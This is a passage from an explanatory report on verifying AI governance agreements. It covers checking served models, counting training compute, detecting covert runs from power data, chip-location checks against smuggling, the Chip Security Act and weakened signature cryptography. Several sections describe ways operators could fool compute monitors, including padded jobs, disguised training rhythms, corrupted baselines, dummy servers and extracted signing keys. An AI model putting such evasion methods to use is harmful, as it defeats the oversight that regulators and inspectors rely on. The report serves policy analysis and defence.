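| Attestation | Chip makers, whoever guards the servers, and reviewers of the software | Suitable chips, software reviews and physical inspections | In commercial use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the proof software and the source of the commitment | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of the answer, with FlashProve | Prototypes |
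| Replay | Whoever repeats the requests | One extra run for each request checked | Free software available; needs the weights |
| Statistical tests | The tester's own copy of the model | Hundreds to tens of thousands of requests | Usable now for open models |

For a regulator that can compel a company to cooperate, replaying random requests looks like the best option today, because it takes little computing and the regulator can punish a provider whose answers don't match. Attestation can cover the requests that nobody replays, if inspectors seal the servers. Proofs make more sense when the provider won't share its weights and the answer matters enough to justify the extra computing, for example if a hospital and its supplier dispute which model gave dangerous advice. The supplier would need to have kept a record of the request and served a version of the model that supports proofs.

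Proofs may soon become practical for more uses. In August, Allen and colleagues still regarded them as early-stage infrastructure, and FlashProve appeared less than three months later. But Anthropic itself calls FlashProve "intermediate progress".

Governments are much harder to check than companies. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's companion study of ways to govern models in use, examined twenty mechanisms and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could answer every inspected request with the approved model while running a different one on servers the inspectors don't know about.

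## Can AI computing be counted without believing the operator?

Replays and proofs can check the work that an operator declares. To find undeclared work, inspectors would have to measure a data centre's total computing and see whether the declared jobs account for all of it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead depends on figures that developers supply, as did the 10²⁶ threshold in an American reporting rule that the government introduced in 2023 and revoked in January 2025. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found no independent technical means of checking that a declared figure is accurate or that a developer has declared every run.

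### Counting what is left over

Baker and colleagues call the missing check compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much work a facility could have done, verify the jobs the operator declared, and subtract that work from the estimate. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, they don't need to know what the operator did with it.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a rated peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could in theory perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In practice, chips training large models commonly do useful work at about half their rated peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. That gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors have verified 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations of declared work, the remaining 0.4 × 10²⁵ is too little to hide a run of 10²⁵.

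Now suppose the operator's engineers are better than the inspectors thought and can reach 65% of the peak. The facility could then have done 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ of them would be unexplained. The engineers could have finished the declared work in 62 days and spent the other 28 on a secret run above the threshold.

Inspectors need a more precise estimate of efficiency for bigger facilities, because the threshold is fixed while the error in the operation count grows with the number of chips. For 100,000 such chips over 90 days, 10²⁵ operations is 1.3% of the theoretical maximum, so inspectors would have to know the efficiency to within about one percentage point.

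Small remainders also add up across sites. Ten data centres that each have 0.4 × 10²⁵ left over have 4 × 10²⁵ in total. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, but Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check well below the total that the rules are meant to catch.

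### Why efficiency is the weak point

A chip may do useful work at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its peak rate, depending on the job, hardware and software. Inspectors can look up the best results on similar jobs, but any efficiency they assume causes problems. If they assume 65%, they will catch the cheat in the example but also suspect an honest operator whose software only managed 45%, because both have verified 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and have no verified work to account for the rest of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such an operator reach the assumed efficiency. Between rival states, that would mean teaching a competitor to train models faster.

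Repeated operations also make the count less certain. During training, a chip works forwards through the model and then backwards, and the backward pass needs results from the forward one. Storing them all takes too much memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Suppose the declared work needed 3.5 × 10²⁵ different operations, and the inspectors' instruments indicate that the chips performed 4.7 × 10²⁵. The extra 1.2 × 10²⁵ could be repetition or a secret run. Rules could forbid repetition, but that would make honest training considerably less efficient. Running a finished model involves no such repetition by default, so it is easier to count.

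An operator can also cheat by overstating how much computing its declared jobs used. It might list one job twice, or submit a program padded with pointless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates and examine the code, but Baker and colleagues expect padding to be the hardest trick to detect.

### Replaying parts of a training run

Inspectors can use a method called proof-of-learning to test the computing a developer declares. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data came next. It hands over hashes of these saved copies before it knows which ones will be checked. Inspectors then pick intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights on the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

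If a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator invented 100 of them, replaying 44 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one invented interval, and takes 4.4% of the original run's computation. The comparison has to tolerate rounding differences between machines. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

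An operator could hide ready-made results in the training data and write code that loads them, so that every interval replays correctly even though the long calculation never took place. Baker and colleagues would require the program to follow the standard form of training, in which a known formula computes each weight update from the data. Inspectors could then swap in their own version of the formula and check whether the results still match.

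Replaying an operator's declared runs lets others check them without taking the operator's word. As with replayed requests, this requires machines that both sides trust with the weights, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### Reading the power supply

Every operation uses electricity, which inspectors can measure by clamping a meter around a supply cable, without relying on the operator's software. Estimating the number of operations from the electricity used is much less certain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured NVIDIA's A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and found that a trillion operations took from 0.8 to 19.5 joules. Most of the difference came from the number format, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more energy than multiplying 8-bit ones. Even within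 one 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 joules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied.

An operator can exploit this range by running its declared job in the way that uses the least electricity and using what it saves for secret work. At 1.1 joules instead of 2.2, it could do the same amount of work again without using more electricity than an honest operator might. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the facility's whole declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use would hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. If inspectors can also re-run the declared job at the settings they observed, and several other restrictions apply,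 the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.059.

In the 10,000-chip example, hiding 41% of capacity would conceal 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU threshold. Hiding 5.9% would conceal 0.46 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. Power data therefore become useful once inspectors have verified the declared work by other means. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter in a cooperative laboratory, so the limits could differ in a real data centre.

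The pattern of a chip's current can also show what kind of work it is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Their software separated training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power draw dips periodically when it updates the model's weights.

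Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises. Software trained on the other disguises still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth updated only a small set of added weights and scattered the updates among long stretches of ordinary answers. The software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

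Software trained on examples of cheating might still miss a new disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to ignore single alarms and look for large groups of chips raising alarms together, which a big secret run should cause.

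The recordings of permitted work have to come from the operator's own chips, so the operator could corrupt them. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The system then completely missed one form of hidden training, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

Putting a meter on every chip would be a large undertaking, so inspectors may have only one slow meter on the building's power supply. Thousands of chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated five-minute recordings. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. An operator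 who varied the work in each step could keep up to 73% of recordings from being detected, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The study used no data from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Inspectors who use their own electricity meters don't have to rely on the chips' internal counters, which the operator's software could falsify. But they need to be sure that nobody has tampered with the meters or brought in electricity through an unmetered cable or a backup generator.

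### Hashing everything that leaves the building

An operator gains little from a secret model that it can't get out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic into and out of a data centre. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show which declared job it belonged to. If the operator has lied about one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one lie.

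An operator might try to smuggle a model out through the timing of its messages or in spare header fields. The device therefore evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers that neither side can choose alone. The operator may also fear that the device is leaking its secrets to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that they get only hashes.

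With this tap, inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's account of what came in and went out. It would not stop a secret training run, and somebody could carry the finished model out on a disk, so the design assumes that guards watch the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

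### Counters that the operator can't reset

The most direct count would come from the chips. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called FlexHEG. It would put a second processor, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and everything else, with both inside a tamper-proof case. The guarantee processor could read all the data and instructions passing in or out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements. It could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

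To show that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, each device would count its own operations. The devices would combine their counts over authenticated connections and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. Inspectors would not learn the exact total or the model's design.

Such counters would cover undeclared work too, but only on chips that have them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would run for years with limited or no guarantees. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

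Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to spread it widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. The second part of the FlexHEG study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists the secure case and a trustworthy guarantee processor among the projects still to be done.

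### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar counting problem with uranium and plutonium. States declare what they hold, and inspectors take measurements. But a large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough to make a bomb possible. A 1% error in measuring the plant's output is therefore ten times that amount. The agency can't close that gap by counting alone, so it also inspects often and uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

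A similar combination could make up for an uncertain estimate of a chip's efficiency. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the servers, install cameras and compare the meters with the operator's declarations. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Baker and colleagues also borrow IAEA practices that protect the operator. Inspectors would read the meters on site while the operator watched, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

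Timing matters more when measuring computing than when measuring plutonium. Inspectors who fail to measure plutonium in March can still measure it in April, unless someone has diverted it, but they can't later measure the work a chip did in March unless an instrument recorded it at the time. If a meter is off for a month, later visits can't recover the missing measurements.

People can fill some of these gaps. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to be able to check an agreement on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowing, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

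A large AI project employs hundreds of people. If 200 of them knew about a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The agreement could hide who has talked by requiring the operator to send staff regularly to a building that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. But a government could tell very few people about the run, choose them for loyalty and threaten their families. The chances would then no longer be independent, and all could fall close to zero.

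### What is ready

Ansari rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms in April 2026. These are the ratings for the methods that bear on counting:

| Evidence | What inspectors no longer have to believe | What they have to trust instead | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying parts of training | That declared runs took place as described | The machines used for the replay, and the tests for faked runs | Needs research and development |
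| Power meters | The operator's own usage figures | The meters, the wiring and the recordings of permitted work | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Network taps | The operator's account of its traffic | The guards who keep out other connections | Not rated separately |
| Counters on the chip, or FlexHEGs | The operator's count for each chip | The chip's makers and the tamper-proof case | Needs research and development |
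| Inspections | The operator's description of the site | The inspectors | Deployable now |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. When the ratings appeared, no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The autumn's experiments have begun to fill that gap, but those on real hardware each used a single chip on a bench. A pilot in a working data centre, with an operator trying to cheat, would be a much harder test.

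### Could rival states trust the same device?

Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on a neutral inspector, so they present FlexHEGs as a substitute. They would address suspicion by letting anyone study the published design and letting every government involved monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the devices to be most distinctive in agreements between states.

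Cankaya and colleagues are more doubtful, and they designed their network tap so that neither side has to trust the other's processor. They cite a survey of chip-checking methods that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. An attacker could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and nobody can repair such a flaw after delivery.

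Taking apart a random sample of devices would deal with some of these threats. If a country had replaced a few per cent of its devices, a moderate sample would probably include a replacement. A flaw built in at the factory would be in every device, including the first one taken apart, but it would be hard to recognise among an enormous number of transistors.

This favours simple devices, because both sides can understand a current probe or an optical splitter much more fully than a processor that can enforce any rule its owners write. Outside sensors and inspectors therefore look more plausible than new chips for an agreement in the next few years, even though they would leave a larger margin of error.

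### Who can switch the chips off?

Critics also worry that monitoring devices would concentrate power. Under the FlexHEG proposal, a guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, for example, and stop the AI chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down every chip with the device. Ansari doubts that better engineering can solve this. The few states that produce advanced chips, led by the United States, would gain leverage over the countries that buy them. Large AI companies might also use controls on computing to hold back academic and open-source rivals, and authoritarian governments could abuse them.

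The usual remedy is to share control. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested that several parties jointly sign each update, and Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. But if any three of five states can approve an update, those three could write rules that disable the other two states' chips. If all five must approve, a single state can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

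Computing can be counted without the power to turn chips off, for example with a meter clamped round a cable. Even where chips need a licence to run, Baker and colleagues suggest letting inspectors see each request but not refuse it. They would also limit monitoring to operators with thousands of advanced chips, which would exempt most universities and small companies.

Without an off-switch, inspectors who found a forbidden run would have to rely on governments to stop it. Similarly, the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't shut down a reactor.

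## How would a regulator know where AI chips are?

Inspectors can measure computing only at data centres they know about, so a regulator also needs a complete account of where the chips went. Otherwise, somebody could hide a training run in a building that no inspector visits. The best evidence of how hard it is to track chips comes from the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has not stopped smugglers from getting them there.

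### Licences, statements and shipping papers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces these export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the documents that go with a legal shipment. The exporter obtains a licence or records which exception applies. The buyer states who will use the chips and for what. The exporter files the shipment's details with the government before the goods leave, the carrier issues a transport document, and the receiving warehouse logs what arrived. An auditor can pick chips at random and check that the names, quantities and destinations match across all the documents.

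Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. NVIDIA sells some directly, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors and many small resellers. NVIDIA isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. It must ask questions when it sees warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. US law covers foreign resellers too, but investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

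BIS also lacks a current inventory. Its records show how many chips a customer has bought over the years, but most customers don't have to record how many they still have. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies.

Grunewald described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Every document up to the import can be genuine. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range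 from tens of thousands to a million.

### Dummy servers for the inspector

BIS can inspect a site in person, but inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the servers had already left for China before the inspection. The conspirators allegedly replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the visit.

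If the allegations are true, an inspector who compared serial numbers with the export file would have found that they all matched. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people who meet them, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its built-in key, which a replica can't do.

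### What a reply time shows

Suppose BIS wants to know whether a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur is still in Malaysia. The chip can sign a message for someone thousands of kilometres away, and the time it takes to reply limits how far from them it can be.

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. Suppose this landmark is in Kuala Lumpur.
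2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 800 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there through fibre would take at least 18 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, but even at the full speed of light the chip would have to be within 1,200 km.

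A regulator learns much less from a slow reply. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km. It could be in southern China, or in Kuala Lumpur on a badly routed connection. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China. A rule based on this check would have to make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply.

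Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China. It is harder to tell Hanoi from China, because the border is less than 150 km away. To rule out China, a landmark would have to be in or near Hanoi, and the chip's reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond.

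### Trials on rented chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how well timing works in practice. They rented chips from cloud providers and timed the connection to each machine from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published locations.

| Chip | Devices that replied | Distance from the claimed site | False sites rejected |
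|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 169 | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 167 | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The V100 result was less precise because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away. An earlier attempt timed the connection from a rented machine to 30 fixed points and narrowed the location only to a circle of 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed site, from Reykjavik.

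One of the 169 devices reported a reply too fast for its published position, so the position must have been wrong, and the researchers discarded the device. The providers were not trying to cheat, and the network test timed the server rather than the chip inside it. To link the chip to the server, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how quickly each part of a chip reads its memory and used the pattern as a fingerprint. The fingerprints distinguished two chips perfectly, but the chips were different models, and two of the same model would be a harder test.

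The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of landmarks.

### Who has to be honest

The calculation depends on three trust assumptions. The first is that the signing key is still inside the chip. If an owner extracted it, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip in China. Researchers have extracted similar keys from server processors. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying each chip by its physical fingerprint instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

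The landmarks must also be trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who controls a landmark can report false times without interfering with the network.

Finally, the checker relies on the chip's maker, which certifies the keys and writes the firmware. NVIDIA says that its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, also uses NVIDIA's servers to check the evidence that the chips sign about themselves. A regulator who used the tool would therefore rely on the seller to tell it whether customers had followed the rules. If BIS ran its own landmarks, it would need NVIDIA only for the keys and firmware.

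NVIDIA first offered the location feature as an option. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 2.5% of the roughly four million data-centre chips that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. Signed evidence works only on its two newest generations of chips, which leaves out the H100.

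### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some check of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group then introduced a version in the House. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version that allowed more time and more choice.

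The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a periodic on-site audit, a check based on signal delay or something else. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* also allowed written certification, but only from a US-based company that kept secure control of the chips. Certification would suit an American cloud provider's own data centre in Malaysia far better than a chain of resellers.

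Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a cheat could prepare for them. Commerce could also take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, which would mean late 2030 if the Act passes this month. The committee's text would sensibly require companies to report any sign of tampering and any case where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

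In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips for China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains.

Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding all three measures to the defence bill the same day. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls Scott the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The final text was still unpublished on 4 December. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose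 between the two.

### Feasible, and safe for customers?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, reports a different view from NVIDIA itself. Foster says the company's representatives reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but NVIDIA's decision less than three weeks later to make its own tool compulsory supports it. The complaint that tracking is untested is fairer, because no published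 trial has involved an owner trying to fool the system.

The industry's other objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to Washington and may buy from Chinese makers such as Huawei. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that location features could give attackers a new way in. Supporters reply that a delay check reveals nothing about the data a chip processes. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling chips outside an approved area).

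That addresses the fear of a remote off-switch better than the fear of bugs, since any firmware that accepts outside messages can have flaws. Foster has also weakened the reassurance by planning a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate. Whoever issued the licences could then shut chips down.

### The chips that don't reply

A smuggler can avoid the timing check by keeping the chip offline. The regulator can notice the missing reply only if it knows that the chip exists and should be online. That requires a registry of sales, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep one listing each chip's serial number and owner. The March text would allow but not require Commerce to keep such a record.

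| Situation | In the registry? | Result of the delay check | Who could find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running where it should be | yes | fast reply | no problem to find |
| Moved to China and online | yes | slow reply | the regulator, who then asks for an inspection |
| Moved to China, replica left behind | yes | silence | an inspector who switches the equipment on |
| Still in a warehouse | yes | silence | an inspector, or the owner on request |
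| Never registered | no | nobody asks | customs officers, informants or intelligence agencies |
| In Malaysia, rented to a banned customer | yes | fast reply | whoever audits the cloud company's customers |

Some chips will stop responding because they break. At one American computing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% of their AI chips each year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, or about four a month, so 500 chips that stopped responding in one month would need another explanation.

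Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. If 5% of a company's chips had gone to China, 60 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Embassy staff would have to check that each chip was genuine, since a smuggler could move a serial number from one chip to another.

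BIS could run this registry as an ordinary database because it would be both the keeper and the main user. A treaty between rivals would need a shared log instead.

No version of the registry would contain the chips that matter most to a determined state, such as those it makes itself or bought before registration began. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where their early system relied heavily on visits to declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA then began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

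## What if the mathematics behind the signatures fails?

A chip signs its reply to a location check, and cameras, model publishers and certificate authorities also use signatures. Each signature depends on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that some of the mathematics protecting the internet is weaker than people had believed.

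Many signatures use an elliptic curve, a set of points that a program can add together. The private key is a secret number with about 77 digits. The signer's program computes the public key by adding a standard starting point to itself that many times, which shortcuts make almost instant. Recovering the private key from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published method. A billion computers that each did a billion steps a second would need more than ten trillion years. If a new idea cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computers would finish in two weeks.

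Anyone who recovers the private key can sign as its owner, and the forgeries pass every check because they use the real key. With no break-in to notice, the owner may never take the usual step of revoking the stolen key.

### What the companies announced

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a program cannot remove them. The companies told the US government first. They have not disclosed the names of the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both intend to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years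 earlier than planned.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed part of this on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC has kept its timetable, under which the most important British systems should switch by the end of 2030.

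Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are affected from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to look for several kinds of cryptography, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not list RSA, an older method related to factoring large numbers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA and would have produced a similar list without any new attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who was briefed on the discovery and advises assuming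 that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

On 6 December, when the public still had no names, Johnson (2026) read the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

This year also brought new attacks on the replacements. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result, a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, found that the algorithm would need vastly more computing to break the standards than earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. But the algorithm also means larger keys would add much less protection against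 quantum computers than people had believed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, which no production system used.

CIRG's members could examine the lattice work because Anthropic had given several of them the papers two weeks earlier, but the public has to trust two companies and a few government agencies about the December weaknesses. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a P-256 signature is therefore in much the same position as someone reading a registry entry.

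### A forger can add to the past

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's signature has to be secure only at that moment. If the signature algorithm fails in 2030, the bank can switch to another, and nobody can go back and impersonate it in 2026. Encryption has to stay secure for longer, because someone who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 could read them in 2030 if the encryption had been broken by then. That is why Valsorda and Hurst put encryption first.

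Someone may need to check in 2040 whether a picture signed in 2026 is genuine. By then, a forger might be able to work out a camera's private key from the public key in its certificate, sign a new picture and date it 2026. Nobody could then tell the genuine pictures from the forgery by their signatures. The camera maker could sign the genuine ones again if it still existed and knew which they were, but nobody could if it had closed. The same applies to an AI model whose publisher has gone out of business.

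A company that signed a false declaration of its training compute could also escape responsibility by claiming that somebody had forged its signature, and the regulator could no longer disprove this with mathematics alone.

### Stamping the old evidence again

An archive can protect old signatures if it has them timestamped before anyone can forge them. Suppose it holds a picture that a camera signed with P-256 in 2025. In 2027, the archive asks a timestamp authority to sign a hash of the picture, the old signature and the old certificate, using ML-DSA. If forging P-256 signatures becomes possible in 2030, anyone checking the picture can still see that the camera's signature existed in 2027. The archive can repeat the process before ML-DSA weakens, without help from the photographer or the camera maker.

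This takes little time or storage even for large collections. An archive with ten million pictures can put their hashes in one Merkle tree and have the authority stamp the root. Each picture then needs a proof of at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. At 5 megabytes a picture, computing the hashes means reading 50 terabytes, which takes about 14 hours at a gigabyte a second.

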